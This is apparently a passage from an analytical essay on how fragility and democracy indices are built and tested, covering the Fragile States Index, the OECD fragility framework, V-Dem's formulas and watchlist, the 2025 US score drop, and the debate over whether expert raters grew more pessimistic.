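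The ninth step raises the problem of circular indicators again. The Fund for Peace counts battle deaths, rebel movements and coups in its security indicator, so the score partly measures the violence it is supposed to warn of. A review on ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian information service, called this a "tautological trap", and ACLED, a project that records political violence around the world, also objects to the overlap. The Handbook recommends removing the shared component before calculating any correlation. A fair test of whether the index predicts civil war would therefore drop the security indicator and probably the refugee indicator.

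Comparing the Fragile States Index with similar indices is easier but proves less. The Korbel School's *Vulnerability to Intrastate Conflict* puts the index on a common scale with those from George Mason University, the Brookings Institution and Carleton University. Agreement among the four would be evidence that they are reliable, but not that they are valid.

### The OECD lets correlations set the weights

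The OECD produces its own measure of fragility, which it defines as exposure to risk combined with too little capacity to cope. Its *Research and methodology* describes the framework in *States of Fragility 2025*, which covers 177 countries and territories. The framework uses 56 indicators, all from public sources, in six dimensions: economic, environmental, human, political, security and societal.

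The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of indicators that varies most across countries. It gives larger weights to indicators that rise and fall together than to an indicator that varies independently. Suppose a dimension had three indicators, with poverty and child mortality correlated at 0.8 and the number of coup plots correlated with neither. The first component would weight poverty and child mortality equally and give coup plots a weight of zero.

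The OECD applies the technique twice. It first analyses the indicators within each dimension, and the first component becomes the country's score for that dimension. It then combines the first two components from all six dimensions in a second analysis to produce the overall score. In the invented example, the dimension's score would therefore leave out coup plots, but the second analysis would include them. Separately, the OECD groups similar countries into clusters and asks experts to rank the clusters by severity.

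Setting weights from correlations avoids the charge that somebody picked them, but the weights still don't reflect how much each indicator contributes to state failure. The Handbook itself warns that correlations need not represent an indicator's real influence. The Fund for Peace assumes that the twelve indicators count equally, and the OECD method relies on correlations, but neither uses past crises to set the weights, as the task force did.

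The two also draw their category lines differently. In the OECD's *Methodological notes* (2025), a score below −1.18 means high fragility and one below −2.7 means extreme fragility, with 43 countries and territories in the first group and 18 in the second. The OECD chose both cut-offs from natural breaks in the data, and they can shift between editions, so a country could change category even if nothing changed there. The Fund's lines at 30, 60 and 90 points are arbitrary but known in advance, which makes them better for testing a prediction. According to the OECD's *Editorial*, the 2025 edition no longer uses "fragile context" as a generic term, because it treats fragility as present to some degree nearly everywhere.

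The OECD's method is easier to check because the OECD shares its code and data on request. The 2015 edition, which used a simpler method and came without its underlying data, showed why this matters. Thomas Scherer, then a doctoral student at Princeton University, tried to reproduce it. His Good Authority article, *The OECD's fragility index is surprisingly fragile and difficult to reproduce*, reports that only 30 of the 70 listed states were in the right categories. North Korea was missing from the OECD's diagram, but in Scherer's version it was the worst country in the world on two of the five dimensions. Scherer tried several readings of the vague parts of the method and got similar results each time. Nobody outside the Fund for Peace could run a full check like this on its index.

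### Before and after the uprisings of 2011

Protests broke out in Tunisia in December 2010 and spread to Egypt, Libya, Yemen and Syria within months. The last edition of the index before the protests came out in mid-2010. *Failed States Index* (2010), a summary on the Arab affairs website al-bab, lists the Arab countries in the three worst bands. Yemen was 15th, and Syria and Egypt were both 48th, in the mildest of the three. Syria had just moved there from a worse band, shortly before its civil war. Tunisia and Libya were not in any of the three bands.

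The previous section's cut-off, the worst fifth, would have given a list of about 35 countries that included Yemen but not Egypt, Syria, Tunisia or Libya. That comparison is a little harsh, because many countries at the top of the index were already in crisis, such as Somalia and Iraq, and the task force left those out of its test. If about 15 such countries were removed, Egypt and Syria would be on the edge of the worst fifth, but Tunisia and Libya would still be well outside it.

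Afterwards the scores rose quickly. Foreign Policy magazine, which published the index with the Fund, noted in its *Special Report* (2012) that Libya, Syria and Egypt had moved the most that year. By the 2013 edition Syria was 21st with 97.4 points, Libya 54th with 84.5 and Tunisia joint 83rd with 76.5. The index recorded the crises only once they were under way. Part of the delay arises because each edition describes the year before, as the QoG Institute at the University of Gothenburg notes in its guide to the data.

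Other measures were no better. *Can We Map State Instability?*, a 2014 blog post, reached the same conclusion after comparing several indices on Syria and Libya. Brookings' 2008 *Index of State Weakness in the Developing World* ranked Egypt 78th and Libya 86th among 141 developing countries. It also stated that it was not meant to predict collapse.

Haken (2013), who works on the index at the Fund for Peace, looked for warning signs in its more frequent data. Several Tunisian indicators spiked in October 2009, when President Ben Ali won a fifth term in a flawed election, and pressures rose sharply again in November 2010, a month before the revolution began. State legitimacy was also worsening in Egypt and Libya in the last quarter of 2010. But Haken found these signals after the uprisings, in countries where they were known to have happened. Judging the signals would require knowing how often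 similar spikes occurred in countries where no uprising followed. Anyone who acted on the first Tunisian spike would also have waited 14 months for the revolution.

### A forecast of the index by its own makers

In December 2019 the Fund published its first early-warning list. Messner and Fiertz (2019) named ten countries they expected to be among the "most worsened" in the 2020 edition. They had high confidence in Burkina Faso, Chile, Ethiopia, Mali and Venezuela, and medium confidence in the Bahamas, India, Lebanon, Mozambique and the United Kingdom.

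Publishing names and confidence levels beforehand is good practice, but this test was weak. The 2020 edition would describe 2019, and by December most of that year had passed. Hurricane Dorian had struck the Bahamas, and deaths in Burkina Faso's conflict had exceeded 540% of the previous year's total. The list was therefore largely a forecast of how the Fund's own analysts would score known events. Messner and Fiertz also did not say how many countries would count as "most worsened", so a country in 15th place could be a hit or a miss.

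A proper test would compare one year's scores with independently recorded crises in later years, and report hits, false alarms and an AUC, as the task force and its critics did. None of the abstracts in the Fund's list of studies reports such a test. One describes a statistical analysis of 149 countries, but it used only 2007 data to study how social, political and economic vulnerability affect one another.

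A note from the IGC (2018), a research centre that works on economic growth in developing countries, argues that fragility cannot be defined without first defining failure. The note defines failure using data on economic decline, institutional change, political turmoil and armed violence. It then defines fragility as the estimated risk of failure, so the estimates can be checked against later events.

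### Does the index measure vulnerability?

The Fund's defenders can reply that the index is meant to describe pressures inside a country, which is useful even without dates, and that nobody could have known a street vendor's death in Tunisia would set off a regional revolt. Messner and Fiertz argue, more specifically, that although analysts may not be able to predict a shock, one that hits a highly fragile state is more likely to spread through the economy, politics and security, and may end in collapse.

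This version of the defence is falsifiable. Among countries that suffer similar shocks, those with worse scores beforehand should break down more often. The uprisings of 2011 are a rough test, because five countries faced mass protests within a few months of one another. Yemen had the worst score and later fell into civil war, as did Syria, while Tunisia had a much better score and avoided one. These three cases fit the claim, but Egypt and Libya don't. Egypt ranked as badly as Syria but had no civil war, and Libya ranked better than both but had one within weeks. Foreign air forces intervened in Libya, so the shocks were not equal, and five cases are too few to settle the question. But the Fund has published scores since 2005, so anyone could repeat the comparison with a larger set of coups, price shocks and mass protests.

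## V-Dem: expert ratings turned into a democracy score

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, publishes the individual ratings behind its scores. The Fund for Peace, by contrast, keeps its search terms secret, so outsiders can't check how a country got its score. V-Dem's two best-known indices are the Electoral Democracy Index, which covers free elections and the freedoms that make them meaningful, and the Liberal Democracy Index, which adds the rule of law and checks on the executive. Both run from 0 to 1. The 2026 edition rates 179 countries for 2025, and some of its series go back to 1789.

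### From five opinions to one estimate

According to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), V-Dem tries to find at least five experts to rate each item in each country, including at least three citizens or permanent residents of that country. Most of the experts are academics. V-Dem turns down people with close ties to political parties or senior officials, and it keeps the experts' names secret because taking part could be dangerous in some countries.

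For most items, an expert picks a level on a short scale, usually 0 to 4, and each level has a written description. On election violence between civilians, for example, 0 means widespread violence with many people dead or displaced, 2 means limited outbursts for a day or two in a small part of the country, and 4 means none. Even with these descriptions, a strict expert may choose 2 where a lenient one chooses 3, so a plain average would depend on which experts answered.

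V-Dem deals with this using item response theory, a type of statistical model that came from educational testing. The model assumes that a country's true level lies on a continuous line and that each expert has their own cut-off points along it. Suppose a strict expert chooses 3 only above 2.6, while a lenient one chooses 3 above 2.2. If the strict expert answers 2 and the lenient one answers 3, they don't disagree about the country, because both answers fit a true level between 2.2 and 2.6. Real experts also make random errors, so the model produces probabilities rather than firm limits.

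V-Dem estimates the cut-offs mainly from cases that several experts have rated. About 12% of the experts also rate a second country. Experts can also rate vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases. Since everyone reads the same facts, differences between their ratings reflect strictness rather than knowledge. The model gives less weight to experts whose ratings fit poorly with their colleagues'. This usually removes noise, but it can reduce the influence of an expert who noticed something the others missed.

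The result is a best estimate with a 68% interval, which widens when experts disagree or when few of them answer. A 95% interval, which many scientific papers report, would be about twice as wide if the errors followed a bell curve.

The model can correct for differences between experts, but not for an error they all share. If all five become more pessimistic in the same year without good reason, the model will show a decline. Researchers disagree about whether such a shift has happened. Coppedge and colleagues tested whether experts' personal characteristics, such as age, sex and education, predicted their ratings. Only country of origin did so consistently, with experts judging their own country more harshly. V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) provides each expert's ratings and estimated reliability, so other researchers can look for further patterns.

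### Why the formula both adds and multiplies

V-Dem first combines related items into parts. Freedom of expression, for example, has eight items, including government censorship, media bias and harassment of journalists. The Electoral Democracy Index has five parts, each between 0 and 1: elected officials (E), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), suffrage (S) and freedom of expression (X). The current formula is:

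Electoral = ½ × (E × C × A × S × X) + ½ × (E/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + X/4)

Half of the score is therefore a product and half is a weighted average. Elected officials and suffrage have less weight in the average because a country can score highly on them just by meeting formal requirements. Three invented countries show the effect of combining the two methods:

| Country | Weighted average | Product | Index |
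|---|---|---|---|
| Clean elections at 0, the other parts at 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.38 |
| All five parts at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| All five parts at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

Coppedge and colleagues combine multiplying and adding because they accept two ideas of what democracy is. On one view, every part is necessary, so the parts should be multiplied. If the government rigs elections, it hardly matters that all adults can vote. On the other view, one part can make up for another, so the parts should be added. Swiss women could not vote in national elections before 1971, but Switzerland was still more democratic than Italy under Mussolini, because people without a vote could organise, strike and read an independent press. Coppedge and colleagues saw no strong reason to prefer either view, so they weighted the two equally.

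The Liberal Democracy Index applies the same idea a second time:

Liberal = P/4 + L/4 + (P × L)/2

Here P is the Electoral Democracy Index raised to the power of 1.585. L is the average of three indices, which measure legislative constraints on the executive, judicial constraints on the executive, and equality before the law together with individual liberty. V-Dem chose the exponent so that a country with 0.5 on the electoral index and a perfect 1 on L would score 0.5 overall.

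Coppedge and colleagues report that the official electoral formula correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with several alternatives, including pure addition and pure multiplication. These correlations suggest that the choice of formula has little effect on how countries rank against each other. But formulas that rank countries in nearly the same order can still give different estimates of how far one country has fallen, which matters for the United States.

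### When a slide becomes an episode

Small yearly changes in a score may be noise, so V-Dem uses a separate set of rules, Episodes of Regime Transformation, to decide when a country is "autocratizing", its word for becoming less democratic. An episode begins with a fall of at least 0.01 on the Electoral Democracy Index in one year, but it counts only if the total decline reaches at least 0.10. Boese and colleagues (2021), in *How democracies prevail*, set out three ways in which it can end:

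- five years pass without a further decline;
- the score rises by 0.03 or more in a single year;
- the score rises gradually by 0.10 over five years.

Suppose a country scores 0.80 in 2019 and then 0.78, 0.77, 0.77, 0.73 and 0.69. Its total decline reaches 0.11 only in 2024, so it would not be on the list from 2020 to 2023. Once it is listed, V-Dem dates the episode back to 2020. Real delays can be much longer. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists Croatia for the first time and dates the start of its decline to 2012.

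The high threshold protects against false alarms, but it makes the count of current episodes a poor leading indicator. Counts for recent years can also rise later, as the count for 2021 did. V-Dem re-estimates its entire dataset every year, including past scores, so anyone predicting these scores should specify which version of the data will be used to check the prediction.

Boese and colleagues counted 96 episodes that began in democracies between 1900 and 2019. Democracies spent 4,374 country-years not already in an episode, so the base rate was about 2.2% a year, close to the task force's rate for political instability. Of the 84 episodes that had ended, only 19 (23%) ended without a breakdown of democracy. The 77% breakdown rate doesn't apply to a democracy that has lost only 0.03, because the count leaves out every decline that stopped before reaching 0.10.

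### The watchlist and its hits

Nord and colleagues publish a yearly watchlist of countries that nearly meet the criteria for an episode. Their 2025 report also identified "near misses", which were at least halfway to meeting them. In the example above, the country had lost 0.07 by 2023, so it would have been at least a near miss a year before its decline qualified as an episode.

According to Democracy Without Borders' *V-Dem report finds global democracy is back at 1978 levels*, the 2026 watchlist includes Bulgaria, Cyprus, Namibia, Portugal and Vanuatu as at risk of democratic erosion. It lists Russia, Sierra Leone and Sudan as countries that may become more autocratic, and Chad, Gabon and South Korea as possible democratizers.

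Nord and colleagues give a partial check on the previous year's warnings. Ten countries joined the list of autocratizers in the 2026 report:

| Status in the 2025 report | Countries that joined the list in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watchlist | Madagascar, Slovakia, Slovenia, Togo |
| Near miss | Croatia, Italy |
| Neither | Cambodia, Kuwait, United Kingdom, United States |

The watchlist flagged four of the ten, or six if near misses count as warnings. Calculating its precision would also require the number of countries on the 2025 list that did not later qualify.

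Even a high hit rate would prove little, because the watchlist is circular in the same way as the Fragile States Index's security indicator. If a country's score has already fallen by 0.08, it needs to fall only another 0.02 for the country to count as a hit. A harder test would use an outcome that V-Dem's experts did not rate, such as a cancelled election or a coup.

The method missed Kuwait and the United States, which fell so far in 2025 that accumulated declines gave little warning. That doesn't explain why it missed Cambodia, where Nord and colleagues describe a decade of marginal declines. The annual revision of past scores may have helped push Cambodia over the threshold.

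### The United States in 2025

V-Dem's steering committee reported that the United States' Liberal Democracy score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025, the largest fall of any country and about three times the second-largest. Only 36 of 25,464 country-years since 1789 had a larger one-year drop. The US Electoral Democracy score fell less, from 0.84 to 0.74.

The 68% interval for the Liberal Democracy score in 2025 runs from 0.51 to 0.62. Doubling its width gives a rough 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.68, which still excludes the previous year's 0.75. The 2024 score is uncertain too, but rating errors that persist from year to year partly cancel out when the two years are compared. Chance disagreement among the experts therefore probably doesn't explain the whole fall, although the interval doesn't account for a shift in mood that they all share.

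Nord and colleagues give figures for the parts of the index that changed most:

| Part | Before | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | 0.90 (2024) | 0.84 |
| Equality before the law and individual liberty | 0.94 (2023) | 0.82 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 (2023) | 0.73 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 (2024) | 0.91 |

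With the 2025 figures, the formula gives 0.58, nearly the official score. For 2024, using the 2023 figure for equality and liberty, it gives 0.76. The electoral index and the three constraints and liberties indices each account for roughly half of the decline. If only the electoral index had fallen, the Liberal Democracy score would have been about 0.66, and if only the other three had fallen, it would have been about 0.67. The fall in legislative constraints, the sharpest in the table, would by itself have lowered the score only to about 0.70.

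The electoral index's part of the decline came mainly from lower scores for freedom of expression, not from ratings of elections. Experts rate most election items only in election years, so the 2025 score carried over their ratings of the 2024 election, which Nord and colleagues describe as free and fair.

This rule limits how far a country's score can fall between elections and delays part of the assessment until the next one. If the other components stayed at their 2025 values, with suffrage and elected officials at or near 1, each 0.1 drop in the clean elections score would lower the Electoral Democracy score by about 0.05 and the Liberal Democracy score by about 0.04. The experts' ratings of the 2026 midterm elections could therefore lower the American score again even if nothing else changed, or raise it if they judge the elections cleaner than those of 2024.

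### One country, three measures

Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* presents V-Dem's scores alongside those of two other organizations. Freedom House, an American non-profit, rates political rights and civil liberties from 0 to 100. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company, rates electoral processes, governance, civil liberties, political participation and political culture from 0 to 10.

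| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Fall as a share of the scale | Largest earlier one-year fall since 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy | 0.75 | 0.57 | 18% | 0.08 |
| Freedom House | 84 | 81 | 3% | 3 |
| EIU | 7.85 | 7.65 | 2% | 0.07 |

As a share of each index's scale, V-Dem's score fell six times as far as Freedom House's and nine times as far as the EIU's.

Part of the gap comes from what each organisation measures. The Liberal Democracy Index includes the constraints that Congress and the courts place on a president, where much of the change in 2025 took place. The EIU also includes participation and political culture, which a president cannot change as quickly. If its five categories count equally, a one-point fall in one category lowers the total by only 0.2, which is the fall the EIU recorded.

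V-Dem's formula widens the gap further. The Liberal Democracy Index has eight parts, five electoral and three on constraints and liberties. The falls in the table of parts, with no change in the other three, average about 0.08 across all eight. The index fell by 0.22 from 2023 to 2025, more than twice as much, because the formula uses multiplication, which compounds several moderate declines. The official formula may be better than a plain average if a weak legislature is more dangerous when the press is also under pressure. But the size of the fall depends on that judgement as well as on the experts' ratings. Even the plain average fell further than the other two measures, so the formula explains only part of the difference.

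The scales also can't be compared point for point. The EIU's American score has moved very little over the years, and its fall of 0.20 in 2025 was nearly three times its largest earlier fall. V-Dem's fall was more than twice its previous largest. By this standard, 2025 was exceptional on the EIU and V-Dem scales but not on Freedom House's, where the American score also fell by 3 points in 2017 and in 2020.

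All three measures show that American democracy declined, but they differ on how much. A prediction made at the end of 2024 that the country's score would fall by at least 5% of the scale within a year would have been right according to V-Dem and wrong according to the other two. A testable prediction about democracy therefore has to name the index as well as the number.

### The items that record concentrated power

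Nine of V-Dem's items most directly reflect a shift of power towards a president or prime minister. V-Dem (2026) lists them in two groups, and Nord and colleagues identify six that fell substantially in the United States between 2023 and 2025.

| Index | Items that fell substantially | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints | Oversight of the executive by other bodies; whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice; role of opposition parties in the legislature | Whether the legislature questions officials |
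| Judicial constraints | Compliance with the high court; compliance with other courts; independence of the high court | Independence of lower courts; whether the executive respects the constitution |

The first two items changed the most. On a scale from 0 to 4, oversight fell from 3.2 to 1.4 and investigations from 3.7 to 2.3.

For research on concentration of power, these nine items are a better guide than the Liberal Democracy score, which also covers topics such as religious freedom and property rights. But they cover only one kind of concentration, because V-Dem rates countries and does not measure democracy inside corporations. A company could gain great economic power without changing any of the nine scores. V-Dem's Egalitarian Democracy Index comes a little closer to measuring economic power, with an item on whether political power depends on wealth or social position.

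Nord and colleagues attribute the American decline not to AI, which no item in the Liberal Democracy Index covers, but to the Trump administration and a Republican-controlled Congress that gave up many of its powers. They note that the president signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor issues. The declines they describe in Hungary, Serbia and India all began by 2010, long before today's AI systems existed. If constraints on leaders weaken further as governments adopt AI, that could therefore be the continuation of an older trend.

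## The dispute over whether democracy or its raters changed

V-Dem's statistical model corrects for some experts being stricter than others, but not for all of them becoming stricter together. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) argued that such a shift probably explains part of the global decline in democracy that V-Dem and Freedom House reported.

In their test, Little and Meng distinguish two kinds of indicator. A countable indicator records a fact that careful people with the same documents would normally record the same way, such as whether the governing party lost an election. A judged indicator records an expert's assessment, such as whether that election was free and fair. Little and Meng reasoned that if democracy were declining substantially around the world, countable indicators should show it too.

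### Incumbents kept losing elections

Leaders who ban opposition parties, take over broadcasters or put loyalists in charge of the vote count mostly do so to stay in office. If a wave of such behaviour were under way worldwide, more governing parties should be staying in power. Little and Meng gathered data on elections, constitutions and the press, most of it from 1980 to 2020, and found little sign of such a wave.

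| Countable indicator | Trend |
|---|---|
| Share of elections that the incumbent party lost | Rose until about 2000, then no clear trend |
| Winner's share of votes or seats | Generally fell from 1980 onwards |
| Legal opposition parties and a choice on the ballot (0 to 1) | Rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stable |
| Constitutions with term limits | Rose after the Cold War, then flat |
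| Attempts to evade term limits, 2000–2018 | 60 attempts in 234 cases, with no clear trend |
| Journalists in jail | Rising since about 2000 |
| Murders of journalists | Falling since about 2008 |

Little and Meng also rescaled twelve countable indicators to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. After 2000 this average generally kept rising slowly, while the expert-based scores fell a little. When they weighted countries by population, the countable average dropped from about 2018, but without India and China the trend again looked much like the unweighted one. They don't deny that democracy has declined in particular countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela.

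Elections can become less fair even if governments keep losing at the same rate, because results also depend on how popular governments are. Suppose that 30% of governments lose when elections are fair. Governments then become less popular, so that 40% would lose a fair vote, but a quarter of those stay in power by cheating. The rate of defeat is still 30%. Little and Meng acknowledged this possibility but knew of no evidence that it had happened.

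### Pessimistic raters or subtler incumbents

One explanation for the gap is that raters have become more pessimistic. Better communications and heavier news coverage may make experts aware of more abuses, or lead them to judge the same abuse more harshly. In the formal model that Little and Meng use, the change in the average score equals the real change plus the change in the bias that raters share. Christopher Fariss similarly argued in 2014 that human rights monitors had become better at finding abuses, so experts who relied on their reports scored governments more harshly.

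The other explanation is that incumbents have become subtler. A leader who once stuffed ballot boxes might now deprive a critical newspaper of advertising, which an expert would notice but which wouldn't show up in a count of banned parties. Little and Meng doubt that this explains the whole gap. If leaders had become better at tilting elections, they should be winning more often and by wider margins, but they aren't. If leaders had switched methods because blatant abuses now had worse consequences for them, there should also be fewer abuses overall.

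The two explanations differ in what they lead an observer to expect:

| Observation | Raters grew more pessimistic | Incumbents grew subtler |
|---|---|---|
| Where judged scores fall | In most countries at about the same time | In countries whose leaders are weakening democracy |
| Which items fall most | The vaguest | Those on the press, courts and civil society |
| Incumbents' election results | No change | Better, unless voters punish them |
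| Ratings of identical facts, years apart | Lower the second time | The same |

Little and Meng show that *New York Times* articles and academic papers on democratic backsliding multiplied in the 2010s. In one dataset, the number of reported backsliding events per affected country more than doubled between 2000 and 2018. Because coverage grew far faster than expert scores fell, they infer that some of the growth reflects attention rather than events. V-Dem's researchers argue that real events may have driven both the ratings and the coverage, since ten-year declines in V-Dem's scores became more common from around 2000, before the surge in academic papers.

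### V-Dem's defence

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) replied for V-Dem in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, arguing that countable indicators also rest on judgement, because someone has to decide how to treat independent candidates or which round of an election matters. In the elections dataset that Little and Meng used, two coders agreed on an average of 83% of cases, ranging from 58% to 98% depending on the item.

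Many countable indicators are also easy to satisfy. One gives a legislature the top score for competitiveness whenever the largest party holds less than 75% of the seats, so a ruling party could go from 45% to 74% without changing the score. Knutsen and colleagues found that China scored a perfect 1.00 on the countable average from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Only four of the twelve indicators had data for China, and a one-party state can satisfy all four. Turkey's best score came in 1980, the year of a military coup.

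Little and Meng (2024) replied in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that they had warned readers not to use the average to score individual countries. They also pointed out that none of their critics disputed the main finding, that electoral competition had held steady. A measure that is wrong about individual countries can still track the global trend if its errors don't change over time.

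Knutsen and colleagues think the errors distort the trend, because 43% of the country-years lack at least a quarter of the indicators, and countries with missing data were more likely to be in decline. But they measured that decline with V-Dem's score, so the same pattern would appear if pessimistic experts had wrongly marked those countries down. This evidence therefore does not show whether the experts are biased.

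Their tests for bias avoid this problem. If a gloomy mood among raters lowered every rating, most countries' scores would fall. Between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's Electoral Democracy score clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11 and showed no clear change in more than 100. Items on elections were the least likely to decline, while items on censorship and the repression of civil society were among the most likely. A shared mood should also make scores move together from year to year, but yearly changes have become, if anything, less alike.

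Knutsen and colleagues also checked whether experts had lowered their old ratings, which V-Dem lets them do each year. For the items in the electoral index, fewer than 1.4% of experts changed any score in 2019 or later, and those who did were not systematically harsher.

These results are good evidence against pessimism that lowers every rating equally, but weaker evidence against pessimism that lowers some ratings more than others. Pessimism might affect a vague item more than a concrete one, or a country already in the news more than an obscure one. An expert whose standards have risen may also never reread old answers. Little and Meng welcomed the tests but noted that none of them directly examines whether raters' standards shifted over time.

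They were also puzzled that V-Dem's leaders rejected their distinction, since V-Dem's codebook separates the factual items that research assistants code from the items that country experts rate. V-Dem's statistical model assumes that only the expert items contain random error. V-Dem therefore also relies on the difference between countable and judged indicators, although it is a difference of degree.

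### Freedom House's reply: the decline is in what nobody counted

Freedom House largely agrees about elections. Its election indicators have barely changed, and improved slightly between 2006 and 2015. The decline it reports comes mainly from civil liberties, with freedom of expression falling the most since 2005. The share of countries it rates "Free" fell from about 46% in 2002–2008 to 43% in 2022.

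Counts of attacks on journalists can be low or falling even as the press becomes less free. The Committee to Protect Journalists, whose figures Little and Meng used, recorded 31 killings of journalists in Russia before 2010 and six afterwards, but Freedom House notes that independent Russian media now exist only abroad. In Nicaragua, two journalists were in prison at the time of Freedom House's reply, but the government had closed 20 independent news outlets in 2021 alone.

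Little and Meng ask why, if leaders have weakened rights so much, they are not staying in office longer. Freedom House answers that attacks on rights do lasting harm even when the leader then loses an election, as Jair Bolsonaro did in Brazil in 2022. This is reasonable if democracy includes civil liberties. But it means the decline need not show up in how long leaders stay in office, which is the outcome countable indicators capture best. That makes Freedom House's claim harder to check against anything other than its own analysts' scores.

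Freedom House tries to limit bias by allowing a score to change only when analysts can point to real events and evidence of their effects. This rule prevents changes based on mood alone, but analysts could still notice more events because newspapers report more of them.

### Predicting expert scores from countable facts

Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, looked for a way to keep the detail of expert scores without the experts' current mood. They assumed that any bias towards seeing decline arose after 2000, and worked in three steps:

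1. They collected 26 countable facts about each country, such as the vote shares of the largest parties, changes of government and the proportion of people with the right to vote.
2. They trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to reproduce expert scores from these facts, using only the years before 2000.
3. They applied the trained model to the facts for 2000 to 2022, which gave an estimate of the scores that experts would have awarded by their old standards.

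The averages below cover 167 countries on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Average score | 2005 | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem electoral index, as published | 0.518 | 0.521 | 0.494 |
| V-Dem electoral index, as predicted | 0.518 | 0.553 | 0.542 |
| Freedom House, as published | 0.586 | 0.555 | 0.526 |
| Freedom House, as predicted | 0.607 | 0.652 | 0.641 |

From 2017 to 2022, V-Dem's published score fell by 0.027, while the score predicted from countable facts fell by 0.011, about two-fifths as much. Most of V-Dem's published averages are within the uncertainty range of the predictions. For Polity, the third index in the study, the predicted and published scores are nearly the same.

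Freedom House is the outlier, with a published average that fell by 0.031 between 2005 and 2017 while the prediction rose by 0.045. The two began to diverge around the 2006 edition, when Freedom House reworded some questions and guidelines and increased its analysts from 14 to 23. Weitzel and colleagues suspect that these changes explain the gap. If so, part of Freedom House's reported decline comes from a change in how it measures, whether or not the new method is better.

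The model can detect downturns. When Weitzel and colleagues trained it on earlier periods, it picked up the declines of the interwar years and the 1970s. But it assumes that countable facts relate to democracy as they did before 2000. If incumbents have since learned to keep elections while weakening the institutions around them, the model will overrate their countries. It rates Hungary, India, Thailand and Turkey, among others, more favourably than V-Dem does. Little and Meng themselves accept that democracy has declined in Hungary, so the countable facts seem to miss some real decline in at least one country.

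Weitzel and colleagues reply that a government that silences the press should do better at the next election, and the model would then register the change. They conclude that "stasis" describes the world's recent record better than backsliding. Two of the four researchers, John Gerring and Daniel Pemstein, also signed V-Dem's reply, so Little and Meng got partial support from inside the project they had criticised. *Measuring electoral democracy with observables* (2026) sets out the full method, which is easy to update, so researchers could use it to check the sharp decline V-Dem reported for the United States in 2025, a year these data don't cover.

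These changes are small. V-Dem's published average fell by 0.037 from its peak in 2012 to 2022. By Little and Meng's arithmetic, scoring ten of the world's roughly 200 countries too low by a fifth of the scale would lower the average by only 0.01. Errors that large would have to affect more than 30 countries to produce the whole decline, but a modest bias across every country would be enough.

### Asking 334 experts about the world and about restaurants

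Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested the pessimism explanation on V-Dem's own raters. They added a five-minute survey to the 2024 round of ratings, and 334 experts completed it. The experts gave their impressions of four trends, on five-point scales from "substantially declined" to "substantially increased":

- democracy around the world over the past decade;
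- democracy in their main country of expertise over the past decade;
- restaurant quality in that country over the past decade;
- democracy around the world over the next decade.

Of the experts surveyed, 88% thought that global democracy had declined and 68% expected further decline. Those who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about their own country. This correlation doesn't show which view influenced the other, since an expert who watches one democracy decline may assume that others are too.

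The experiment therefore varied the order of the questions. A random 46% of the experts answered the question about global democracy before the two about their own country, and the rest answered it after. If pessimism about global democracy affects how experts judge their own country, those who answered the global question first should rate their own country lower. Marquardt and colleagues preregistered this hypothesis and converted the answers to a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase).

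| Trend in the expert's own country | Own country first | World first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The reminder had no statistically significant effect on experts' views of local democracy, but it made them less enthusiastic about local restaurants. Marquardt and colleagues included the restaurant question to test whether pessimism spreads to unrelated subjects. They interpret the two results as a sign that experts don't let general pessimism affect their judgments of the subject they know best.

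Their figures support only a weaker conclusion. The effects on views of democracy and of restaurants differ by 0.04, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.12, so the survey can't show that experts' views are less affected on one topic than on the other. It was also too small to reliably detect small effects. It would have detected a true effect of 0.05 on views of local democracy only about a third of the time, and an effect of 0.10 in 87% of cases.

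Marquardt and colleagues acknowledge that the treatment was also weak. Both groups had lived through the same decade of bad news, and the question only reminded one group of it. The experiment can show whether a reminder changes an answer within five minutes, but not whether ten years of headlines raised everyone's standards. It also measured the experts' impressions rather than their V-Dem ratings, which they had already submitted.

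Marquardt and colleagues therefore compared the survey answers with those ratings. For each expert, they calculated how much the ratings of the expert's main country had changed between 2012 and 2023. On the items in the Liberal Democracy Index, moving from the most pessimistic to the most optimistic view of the world was associated with a rating change 0.09 of the scale more positive. For views of the expert's own country, the difference was 0.16. They conclude that global pessimism plays a minor role at most.

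That conclusion holds for any single country, where local events matter far more than a difference of 0.09. It is less secure for the global average, because a bias that small could still account for much of the trend in dispute. The typical expert scored 0.18 on the question about the world, and a neutral expert would score 0.50. If the whole association were causal, replacing the actual experts with neutral ones would raise the rating change by about 0.03 (0.32 × 0.09), roughly offsetting the average change of −0.03 on those items. The association is probably not wholly causal, because taking local events more seriously may itself give an expert a darker view of the world.

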